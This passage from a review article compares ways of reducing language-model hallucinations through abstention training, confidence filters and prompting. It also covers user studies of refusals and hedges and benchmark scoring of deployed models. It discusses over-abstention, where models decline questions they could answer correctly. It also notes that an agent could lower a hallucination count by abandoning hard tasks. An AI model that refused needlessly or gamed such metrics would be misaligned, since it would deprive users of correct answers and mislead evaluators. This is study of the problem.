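TAPS gives developers much more control over coverage than TruthRL does, because they can move its cut-off after training and get any coverage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and its coverage varied by less than five points in eight of the nine settings. In a separate series on Qwen2.5 7B, raising the abstention reward from −1 to −0.9 made coverage drop abruptly, and further increases changed little. Gao and colleagues' account of group normalization predicts this.

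Zhang, Wang and colleagues dropped every question on which any method produced malformed output. These failures came mostly from the untrained models, so dropping the questions helped the simple filter and not TAPS. Their automatic judge matched human judgments on 91% of 300 outputs, and 25 of the 27 disagreements were right answers that it did not mark as correct, so the true risks are probably a little lower than reported.

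A more serious limit is that they fitted and tested each probe on questions from the same dataset. Terven and colleagues found that such a filter can fail on other questions, as did Moon. The trained methods had the same advantage, since each model was tested on the dataset it learned from. This comparison therefore doesn't show that either approach would stay selective when users ask about something else.

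### Correct answers lost to prompts and decoding changes

Developers who can't retrain a model often instruct it to admit uncertainty or check its own answer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured how many correct answers models lose under such interventions. They focused on high-confidence errors, which a confidence filter lets through. Among answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95%, about 4% were wrong for the base version of Mistral 7B and 25% for the instruction-tuned version.

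They took 4,422 questions that tuned models had answered at that level of confidence, half correctly and half incorrectly, and applied five interventions. They had decided in advance that an acceptable method must keep at least 97% of the correct answers, a share called retention.

| Intervention | Confident errors removed | Confident right answers retained |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to say "I do not know" unless completely confident | 5.6% | 65.2% |
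| Second turn asking the model to review its answer | 4.9% | 81.4%, and 1.9% for one model |
| Agreement among repeated samples | 6.8% | 97.4% |
| DoLa, which contrasts the model's earlier and later layers | 8.3% | 97.1% |
| Cut-off on the uncertainty of the output | 4.8% | 97.0% |

The model that retained 1.9% of its correct answers was Tulu 3 8B, a version of Llama 3.1. The review prompt turned 407 of its correct answers into refusals, which implies that about 8 of 415 remained. The prompt may have encouraged this by instructing the model to reply "I do not know" or give a correction if its answer contained any error or uncertainty. A careful user might naturally make the same request.

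Huang and colleagues list the hedging prompt's 65.2% figure under Llama 3 8B in one table, but an appendix attributes it to Qwen3-8B, on which the prompt eliminated 209 right answers. If the 5.6% and the 65.2% came from the same model, the prompt would have withheld right answers six times as often as wrong ones, which is hard to believe. The 65.2% is good evidence that a hedging prompt can suppress many right answers, but the row doesn't reliably show how many are lost for each error avoided.

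The three interventions that met the 97% requirement could still remove more right answers than wrong ones in real use, where the two aren't equally common as they were in the test. On the full set of 22,267 questions, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave 4,996 right and 596 wrong answers with high confidence. If DoLa kept 97.1% of the right ones and removed 8.3% of the wrong ones, it would remove 49 errors but also lose 145 correct answers.

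Retention also covers only answers that the model first gave with high confidence. A hedging prompt probably withholds a larger share of the right answers given with less confidence, so the loss of right answers in ordinary use could be greater than measured.

These results seem to conflict with the success of sampling filters at equal coverage. Within the high-confidence group, agreement among ten samples separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, because the models repeated the same wrong answer most of the time. The results probably differ because Zhang, Wang and colleagues filtered all answers, including the many uncertain ones that are easy to catch, while Huang and colleagues kept only the hardest cases. Probes did better than sampling even on these hard cases. In Mistral 7B, a probe near the last layer ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 80% of the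 time.

Huang and colleagues modify DPO to limit how strongly training can favour one answer over another. They report up to 35.3% fewer confident errors than standard DPO. That figure comes from the eighth pass through the training data, by which point standard DPO had raised confident errors from 1,615 to 2,409. Eight passes of the modified version reduced them to 1,559, which is 3.5% below the starting count. Limiting the damage from long training is useful, but a developer who planned to stop after one pass would have gained only 2.4%.

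### The case for the trained methods

Across the three papers, methods that made a model withhold more answers were rarely better than a good confidence filter at selecting which answers to withhold, and several were worse. The gains that remained at equal answer rates, in TruthRL and the released FactAlign model, came largely from better answers. Defenders of the methods have three replies, each with some merit.

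In these small re-runs, Amatya and colleagues trained each method once on their common model, changed only a small set of added parameters and used far less computation than the methods' inventors. FLAME is meant to learn from a model's own answers, but in the common test it learned partly from answers written by a different, older model. Finding no significant gain under these conditions is weak evidence against the full method. A modest gain would not have been detectable on SimpleQA, since the untrained model got only 34 questions right in 1,000 and ten more would have been hard to tell from chance. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that larger models, longer training or full fine-tuning might give different results.

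Larger models may also be better at predicting which questions they can answer correctly. That would help abstention training, but it would also improve a filter's confidence signal, so it doesn't favour training over filtering. None of the three papers compared the two methods on models above eight billion parameters or on models that can search the web. Zhang, Wang and colleagues list retrieval as future work.

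The strongest reply is that better answering is a real gain, whatever its source. TruthRL corrected more answers than it spoiled in all nine settings, and a person who gets a right answer instead of a wrong one benefits whether or not a formula assigns the improvement to G_ans. But TAPS shows that ordinary accuracy training gives a similar improvement, so the reward for abstaining may not be responsible for it. A trained model still takes less compute to run than a sampling filter, which needs ten extra answers per question, and it needs no labelled examples after training.

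Abstention training may also teach the model something useful that doesn't show in the averages. Zhang, Wang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL on Qwen3-8B so that it could decline even more questions. On Natural Questions and PopQA, this combination sometimes had lower risk than TAPS at low coverage, while TAPS did better near TruthRL's own coverage. The combination would suit users who can't tolerate errors and so want low coverage, but not those who want more questions answered, because it can't answer questions that TruthRL has already declined.

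## How users judge refusals, hedges and confident detail

The comparisons so far count right answers, wrong answers and refusals, but they don't show how people react to each. Researchers have measured how satisfied people are with a reply, how much they trust it, and whether they make a correct decision about it. They measure trust through people's ratings and how often people adopt the answer as their own. A decision is correct if the person ends up with the right answer, by accepting a true reply or rejecting a false one. A confident false reply can satisfy people and gain their trust but lead them to the wrong answer.

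### Refusals compared with wrong answers

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 adults in the United States each rated 18 replies to general questions from TruthfulQA. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a correct answer and a deliberately false one to each question. Some refusals stated only that the system was unable to answer, while others also gave a reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information. The table shows what each of the five groups saw and how satisfied they were with the refusals, on a scale from 1 to 5.

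| Group | Right answers | Wrong answers | Refusals | Satisfaction with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 9 | 9 | 0 | – |
| Few, unexplained | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.23 |
| Few, explained | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.91 |
| Many, unexplained | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.24 |
| Many, explained | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.41 |

In all four groups that saw refusals, participants were most satisfied with right answers, less with wrong ones and least with refusals. Satisfaction scores calculated from the published averages were about 3.8 for right answers and 3.0 for wrong ones.

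Participants rated the wrong answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the right ones, yet still found them more satisfying than a refusal. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people may value a definite answer for its own sake. However, the ratings imply that participants gave the wrong answers about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, slightly above the middle of the scale. Many participants may have preferred an answer that could be right to no answer, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer an answer they know to be false.

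Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction by 0.68 points when there were two refusals, but by only 0.18 points, which was not statistically significant, when there were four. Average satisfaction across all 18 replies was 3.21 with two explained refusals and 3.38 with none, a barely significant difference. Both groups rated the actual answers at about 3.4, so the whole difference came from the two refusals.

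Participants also rated the system as a whole on 13 items, including how competent, trustworthy and useful it was. These ratings didn't differ between the five groups, except that people with a high need for cognitive closure (a strong preference for definite answers over uncertainty) rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. These people were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a developer who made a system refuse less often to please them would expose them to errors they are less likely to notice.

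### Trust in the other answers

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that people trust a system's answers more when it refuses questions it is unsure about. Participants judged the answers from refusing systems to be no more accurate, and no more confident, than those from the system that never refused.

But the answers weren't more accurate. The researchers replaced right and wrong answers with refusals in equal numbers, so half of the remaining answers were wrong in every group. Participants who gave the refusing systems no extra credit were therefore correct. Testing whether people reward selective refusal would require a system that mostly refuses questions it would get wrong, and some way for participants to learn how reliable its other answers are.

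### Hedges and users' own answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions, with or without replies from a fictional search engine built on a language model, and measured their decisions as well as their trust. First-person hedges in the replies lowered participants' confidence in the system and their tendency to agree with it, but made their own answers more accurate. A developer who chose between versions with and without hedges by user trust alone would therefore remove hedges that helped people answer correctly. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) note in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that impersonal hedges such as "there is an uncertainty, but…" were less effective.

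*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could therefore be chance, but the gap between 4% and 92% is too large for that.

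Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether the same wording has the same effect in other languages. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they read only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. The researchers also measured how often GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to exam questions were wrong, and multiplied this error rate by the rate at which people relied on the replies.

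| Language | Relied on strongly worded replies | Strongly worded GPT-4o answers that were wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak, but Japanese speakers often discounted the hedges. The same people relied more on Japanese replies than on English ones when the replies contained any expression of confidence. A model with well-matched hedges in English could therefore still mislead readers in Japanese.

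The products are rough estimates. They assume that people rely on a strongly worded answer equally often whether it is right or wrong, although someone who sees the whole answer might spot a mistake. They also don't account for how often the model uses strong wording, which was 42% of the time in English and 53% in German. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the error rates may not apply to current ones.

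Earlier work cited by Rathi and colleagues found that people rely on plain answers, which express neither certainty nor doubt, even more than on answers that express certainty. Users can therefore overtrust a model that merely leaves out hedges.

### Marking the uncertain parts of an answer

A single hedge doesn't tell a reader which part of a long answer is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer eight difficult medical questions, then compared three ways of marking uncertainty in the same replies. One group saw a single score for the whole reply. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score. A third saw darker shading on words to which the model had given a lower probability. A fourth saw no marks. Each group had 48 people. Half of the replies were wrong, and participants could follow links or search the web before giving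 a yes-or-no answer.

| Marking | Agreed with the model | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Own answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole reply | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the markings significantly changed how often people were right. Marking each word raised agreement with the model, and the other two markings lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also checked less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without marks, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Their searches were more selective, since they searched on 34% of the questions the model got wrong and 16% of those it got right.

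The results for word marking show how trust can rise without better decisions. If r is the share of the model's replies that are right, the share of correct decisions on a yes-or-no question is

r × (agreement when the model is right) + (1 − r) × (1 − agreement when it is wrong)

Marking each word raised users' agreement with the model from 83% to 89% when it was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. Half of the replies were wrong, so the two changes cancel out. If 90% of replies had been right, the same changes in agreement would have raised the share of correct decisions from about 79% to 84%. If only 20% had been right, the share would have fallen from about 55% to 52%. Marking that makes people more trusting therefore improves decisions when the model is reliable and worsens them when it is unreliable. By the same arithmetic, a hedge that makes people more doubtful of every answer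 could worsen decisions if the model is usually right.

The three designs differed in where the scores came from and how they looked, as well as in their level of detail, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of finer marking. The scores were also unreliable, because GPT-4o-mini was often overconfident in wrong answers.

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested marks on longer texts, including biographies. Eighteen people checked answers written by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with only five checks per answer. One version labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. In the other, the U-Lens system ranked specific doubtful details and explained what might be wrong with each. With U-Lens, people wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on correct claims, compared with 1.75 with the labels, and finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They judged 72.5% of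 the checked claims correctly, compared with 62.5%, but with so few people the difference was not significant.

The marks may also have made people trust the unmarked text too much. Six participants worried that focusing on the marked details fragmented their reading, and one said they would never check an unmarked sentence. If a filter misses a confident error, marking other details may make that error more convincing.

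Mei and colleagues had also watched 12 other people read long answers without marks. Highly specific details often made these readers suspicious, but so did vague passages. Replacing an exact date with a decade may therefore not earn a reader's trust, even when it makes the claim more likely to be true. Readers also did not suspect every detail. In the main study, 13 of the 18 participants said U-Lens drew their attention to facts they would normally have assumed were right, such as a person's birthplace.

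### How ratings become rewards

Developers often train models on people's preferences. Raters compare two replies to the same request, a reward model learns to predict which one they will choose, and training then makes high-scoring replies more common. In the usual form, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Suppose a refusal has a reward of zero and raters prefer a right answer to a refusal 95% of the time, which gives the right answer a reward of 2.94. The answer threshold then depends on how often raters prefer a refusal to a wrong answer.

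| Raters who prefer the refusal to a wrong answer | Reward for a wrong answer | Answer threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.85 | None: answering always pays |
| 60% | −0.41 | 12% |
| 80% | −1.39 | 32% |
| 95% | −2.94 | 50% |

The threshold reaches even 50% only if raters dislike wrong answers as much as they like right ones and also notice the errors. If they choose the refusal 95% of the time when they spot an error but mistake half of the wrong answers for right ones, they choose the refusal over a wrong answer only 50% of the time. The wrong answer's reward and the threshold are then both zero.

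Nahar and colleagues warn of this effect. In their example, a rater may realize that "State College" could be the wrong answer for Pennsylvania's capital in 1850 but still prefer it to a refusal. They had participants rate one reply at a time and did not train a model on the ratings, so the link to training is an inference.

Other researchers suspect that preferences also favour assertive and long answers. Rathi and colleagues cite a 2023 paper that suggests overconfident wording comes from training text from online forums, where questions sound confident and answers are often hedged, and from preference training, because people prefer replies that sound more certain. *Why Bother Me Again* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work for the claim that models favour long replies and settle ambiguous requests by guessing, but doesn't test it. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently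 than ever* (Axios, 2026) quotes an expert who lists speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion as developers' goals, and points out that none of these is the same as truth.

The training experiments described earlier provide more direct but mixed evidence. Long preference training increased confident errors in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, and in the re-run of FLAME an automatic judge usually preferred the less precise model's answers. But GPT-4o, as judge, favoured answers less when they were padded with true but less relevant claims, so it did not simply favour length. Instruction tuning also made some of the models tested by Ling and colleagues abstain more, so later training doesn't always make models more likely to answer.

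These results make it plausible that ratings push models towards confident answers, but they don't show how large the effect is. A developer could measure it by collecting two sets of ratings for the same replies, one from raters who don't know which answers are right and one from raters who do, then training a copy of the model on each set.

### Whether users who bear the cost prefer caution

One objection to the satisfaction results is that users would prefer caution if they suffered the consequences of errors. Participants in the refusal study lost nothing by accepting a false answer. Nahar and colleagues accept that in medicine, law or security a hallucinated answer can do far more harm than an unsatisfying refusal, and they advise developers against relaxing a refusal policy solely because users are dissatisfied.

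When people could look up an answer instead of relying on the model, they almost always did so after the model said "I'm not sure". The refusal study gave participants no such alternative, and a refusal is much less of a problem when the person can look elsewhere.

The satisfaction ratings give a rough idea of how harmful an error would have to be for a refusal to be as good as an answer. An answer with an even chance of being right has an average satisfaction of about 3.4, compared with 1.23 for an unexplained refusal. The two would be equal only if discovering an error later lowered the user's satisfaction by about 4.3 points, more than the whole range of the scale. For an explained refusal, rated 1.91, the drop would have to be about 2.9 points. Satisfaction ratings are a poor measure of harm, but the calculation suggests that minor errors would not make people prefer a refusal, whereas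 a wrong dose or a missed deadline easily could.

People also have to discover the error. In experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, which Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes, more than half of participants chose to consult ChatGPT when they didn't have to, and they tended to accept its answers, even wrong ones. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that people in a study by Wharton researchers accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time and were more confident than those who worked without AI. Someone who acts on a wrong answer but blames the bad result on something else won't learn from it to prefer caution.

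Knowing that a system makes mistakes may not stop people from using it. Nick Hagar, a researcher at Northwestern University, says people who get their news from chatbots know the answers are imperfect but keep asking anyway, according to CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy* (2026). This may be reasonable for someone who wants a quick summary of the news, where an error usually does little harm.

The reply is therefore strongest for people who face serious consequences from a wrong answer, can find out that it was wrong and can get the information elsewhere. For everyone else, the harm from errors may not make caution more popular, even where caution would leave them better informed.

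### What short paid tasks leave out

Most participants in these experiments were online workers answering questions that researchers had chosen. In the refusal study, they typically spent 17 minutes and earned $2.94. They had no personal reason to want the answers, couldn't rephrase a question after a refusal and never found out which replies were false. Such a task can measure first reactions, but not whether someone returns to a cautious assistant after a month or stops using a confident one after a serious mistake.

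The mix of replies was also artificial. Half of the answers were wrong in both the refusal study and the medical study. The medical study also put links and a search box next to each reply, which may have encouraged checking. At most 22% of the replies in the refusal study were refusals, while GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions, so the effect of much more frequent refusals is unknown.

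Only the U-Lens study used long answers, and its participants were all between 18 and 26. None of the experiments asked people to choose between a short, mostly accurate biography and a longer one with more true claims and more false ones. Researchers could offer that choice repeatedly, reveal the false claims after each round and see whether people switch to the shorter version.

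## What deployed models show about accuracy and abstention

A released model is the combined result of many training methods and design choices. Outsiders can measure how often it answers correctly, answers incorrectly or declines to answer, but they can't see which methods or choices produced those results.

### Two OpenAI models with similar accuracy

In OpenAI's September 2025 summary of their paper, Kalai and colleagues compared gpt-5-thinking-mini with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA. The figures come from the GPT-5 system card, the testing and safety document OpenAI published with the model. The last row is calculated from the others.

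| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right, as a share of questions attempted | 46% | 24% |

The newer model was slightly less accurate than o4-mini, giving two fewer right answers per 100 questions, but it also gave 49 fewer wrong ones.

If a perfect filter had chosen 48 questions for o4-mini to answer, it would have got 24 right and 24 wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini did almost as well, with 22 right and 26 wrong. None of the filters in the experiments described earlier came close to perfect, so gpt-5-thinking-mini probably also knew some answers that o4-mini didn't. Still, more than half of gpt-5-thinking-mini's answers were wrong. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns, both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

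OpenAI treats the lower error rate as the improvement. In its summary, it states that errors are worse than abstentions and cites its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to the Model Spec, indicating uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong.

### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark that penalizes errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, has 3,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that no longer distinguished between models, so most models score lower on the new version, and scores from the two versions can't be compared directly. The models answer without tools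 such as web search.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and a declined question counts as zero.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong, partial and declined answers together.

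This hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either answered wrongly or declined, not among all questions. A model with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones has a rate of 100%, because it never declined. A model with 20 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 40 declined questions has a rate of 50%, although it made twice as many errors.

A model with very little knowledge can therefore get a very low hallucination rate. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed for the previous version, at 1%.

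### Models that guess and models that decline

The three measures are enough to estimate the breakdown of each model's replies. In the table, the wrong and declined shares and Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy are calculated from rounded figures, so rows may not add up to exactly 100. The last column includes partial answers.

| Model | Version and date | Net score | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial |
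|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1, March 2026 | 16 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1, March 2026 | 33 | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 1, April 2026 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1, November 2026 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1, November 2026 | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

The two older Gemini models show the same pattern as the SimpleQA pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about one fewer right answer per 100 questions than Gemini 3 Pro, and 18 fewer wrong ones. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points. A reader who took that to mean 38 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions would think the improvement was about twice as large as it was.

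In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Argon was not in the top three on net score, so it scored at most about 46. Given its 4% hallucination rate, that means it got no more than about 48% of the questions right and declined or only partly answered about half.

Whether Fable or Carbon is better depends on the penalty for errors. Fable gave about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and 17 more wrong ones. It scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.54 times the credit for a right one. At that penalty, a model should answer only when it has more than a 35% chance of being right. Someone who will check the answers might prefer Fable, while someone who will copy them unchecked into a report should prefer Carbon.

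The balance between accuracy and caution in a developer's models can change from one year to the next. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy. A year later, an Anthropic model led on accuracy, and two Google models had the lowest hallucination rates.

### Breadth of knowledge in KGHaluBench

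AA-Omniscience uses questions with short answers. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on longer answers. Its program picks a random subject from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and prompts the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts. For Robin Williams, these were his occupation, place of birth and children.

The scoring has three stages. A language model first checks whether the reply declined to answer. The program then compares the reply with a description of the subject and counts it as a hallucination if the two are too different. Only replies that pass reach the third stage, which checks the three facts and counts a missing fact as wrong. A hallucination here means a reply that seems to describe the wrong subject, so a reply that passes may still contain false claims.

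Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, two small open models, each described the right subject in 38.80% of replies. Llama declined 31.20% of the questions and hallucinated on 30.00%, while Gemma declined 2.53% and hallucinated on 58.67%. Robertson and colleagues take the matching figure as a sign that the models have equally broad knowledge, and attribute Llama's lower hallucination rate to its higher abstention rate.

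However, the matching 38.80% figures don't show that the models know the same amount, because Llama attempted only 69 questions in 100 and might have described some of the other subjects correctly if it had tried. Llama's caution went with far fewer errors, but the comparison doesn't show how many good answers it withheld. The gap in breadth also shrinks under the published measure, which counts only attempted questions and gives rates of 43.64% and 60.21%.

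The table below gives results for six of the models. Except for the abstention rates and final scores, the figures are calculated from the published rates. The column of correct facts covers all the facts requested, including those in declined questions.

| Model | Right subject | Wrong subject | Declined | Requested facts given correctly | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% | 18% | 28.9 |
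| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% | 19% | 19.5 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 22% | 22% | 55.9% | 11% | 29.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78% | 22% | 0.4% | 49% | 48.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46% | 4% | 49.7% | 33% | 49.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 7% | 49.4% | 30% | 46.2 |

GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the KGHaluBench questions. Compared with GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI released a few months earlier, GPT-5-mini described the wrong subject about 18 fewer times per 100 questions, but it also described the right subject about 32 fewer times. The tradeoff was much better on SimpleQA, where the newer small model gave 49 fewer wrong answers than o4-mini and only two fewer right ones. The questions probably explain most of this difference. o4-mini got three-quarters of the SimpleQA questions wrong, so declining would give up few right answers, whereas GPT-4.1-mini usually recognized the subjects in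 KGHaluBench.

This loss is hard to see in the final score, which gives three points for three correct facts and one point for declining, then adjusts for question difficulty. GPT-5-mini got about a third of its score from declining, which put it slightly ahead of GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 10 points more than Gemma although it gave only a little over half as many correct facts. It also described the wrong subject in about half of the replies it attempted, so a model that declines often isn't necessarily good at choosing when to decline.

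Robertson and colleagues warn that declining too often can make a model much less useful, and suggest that models point users to reliable information when they decline. Their automatic check of the subject agreed with human judgment only 79% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

### Why these comparisons can't isolate a mitigation

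Compared with its predecessor, a newer model may have more parameters, different training data, longer reasoning and different rewards, any of which could change both how much it knows and how often it declines to answer. The fall in errors from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro could come from a change in training that rewarded abstention, or from better calibration with another cause.

Even a single model's abstention rate depends on the test conditions. In the system card figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstains on 52% of SimpleQA questions and answers 22% correctly. The *Nature* article described earlier reports 63% and 16.0% for GPT-5-mini, which is probably a version or setting of the same model. The 11-point difference in abstention is larger than the difference in accuracy between either measurement and o4-mini.

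A chat assistant with web search will find many answers it would otherwise have to guess or decline to give, so tests without tools may not reflect what its users see. Search could make abstention rarer, but it could also make the remaining errors harder to spot because they come with a source.

Outside researchers can test a released model with and without permission to decline, as Ling and colleagues did, to measure how many correct answers it misses by declining. But they would need the developer's intermediate versions of the model to find out which training step made it cautious.

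### Public scores that leave out abstention

A developer can report a hallucination rate or an accuracy figure without the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers needed to interpret it. The Next Web (2026) reported that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. If that rate is the share of questions answered wrongly, the model could have learned eight more answers per 100 questions, or it could have declined 32 more questions, 24 of which it would have answered correctly. Users would get more correct answers in the first case and fewer in the second.

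An accuracy figure alone doesn't show how often a model answers wrongly and how often it abstains. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. The other 29.8% could be mostly errors or mostly abstentions. For a harder test in 12 languages, based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, the digest highlights the share of wrong answers, 12.1%, which was the lowest of the models compared. The remaining 87.9% could include abstentions, so someone who saw only these two figures might wrongly think the model was right 88% of the time on the harder test.

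Developers' figures can also change after release. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, because the evaluation had been misconfigured.

Some independent leaderboards now count errors, though usually as a small part of the total. Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis' overall index weights AA-Omniscience accuracy at 10% and the hallucination rate at 5%, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, also has a 10% weight but measures only correctness, so a wrong answer gets the same score as a blank.

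The hallucination rate can also cancel out a gain in accuracy on this index. Suppose that, in every 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 learned the answer to one it now declines. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 22/32 (about 69%) to 22/31 (about 71%), because the same number of errors would be divided by fewer replies that aren't correct. The higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to the index and the higher hallucination rate would subtract about 0.11, so the score would be practically unchanged.

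Abstention is similarly difficult to handle in tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, has 120 tasks such as writing memos and disclosure schedules from case documents. Since version 1.1, a document with even one material hallucination, such as a claim that contradicts the case file, scores zero on the main measure. Artificial Analysis made this change after legal experts in Harvey's studies said hallucinations were a main reason they preferred one otherwise comprehensive document to another.

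An agent that abandons a task also scores zero, so submitting a low-confidence document can't lower its score on this measure. The separate count of hallucinations per task excludes abandoned tasks, so an agent can lower that count by abandoning the hard ones. Neither measure credits an agent for completing the parts of a memo it can support and marking the rest as unresolved, unless the rubric includes that as a criterion.

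## Ways to report both errors and lost content

An abstention is neither right nor wrong, so anyone who rates a model with a single number has to decide what it is worth. Researchers usually decide this implicitly when they choose a score. The table gives the value of an abstention under four common scores, following Zhang, Wang and colleagues, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0. It also gives the policy that would get the best result under each score.

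| Score | Value of an abstention | Policy with the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0, the same as a wrong answer | Answer everything |
| Hallucination rate | 1, the same as a right answer | Decline everything |
| Accuracy minus hallucination rate | 0.5 | Answer when more than 50% likely to be right |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | None, because abstentions are left out | Answer only the surest question |

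On this scale, the score for an abstention equals the confidence above which answering scores better on average than abstaining. With a penalty of 3 for errors, an abstention scores 0.75.

Accuracy on attempted questions leaves out abstentions, which gives the same score as crediting each declined question with the model's average accuracy on the questions it answered. Answering another question therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above that average. A model that gets 90% of its attempted questions right would lower its expected score by answering one it has an 85% chance of getting right.

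### Two models under each score

This choice matters a lot for the two models in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' earlier example. The cautious model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the bold model answers 80% and gets 90% of those right.

| Score | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.05% | 8% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 99% | 90% |
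| Accuracy | 4.95% | 72% |
| Accuracy minus hallucination rate | 4.9 | 64 |

The cautious model does better on the first two scores and the bold model on the last two. With a penalty of λ per error, the cautious model scores 4.95 − 0.05λ per 100 questions and the bold one 72 − 8λ. The bold model scores higher until λ reaches about 8.4, which corresponds to an answer threshold of about 0.89. Someone who prefers the cautious model for its lower hallucination rate is therefore assuming, perhaps without realizing it, that an error does more than eight times as much harm as a right answer does good.

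None of these scores measures how well a model decides when to abstain. If the bold model withheld half of its answers at random, its hallucination rate would fall from 8% to 4% and its accuracy from 72% to 36%, but it would be no better at choosing which questions to decline. Comparing the models at matched coverage, as described earlier, avoids this problem.

### Scores at several stated penalties

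Kalai and colleagues' open-rubric tests, described earlier, state the penalty for an error, and an evaluator can publish a separate score for each penalty. In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues used penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 to re-test the consistency check that had lowered the accuracy of four frontier models. Each cell gives the score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Stated penalty of 0 | Stated penalty of 1 |
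|---|---|---|---|
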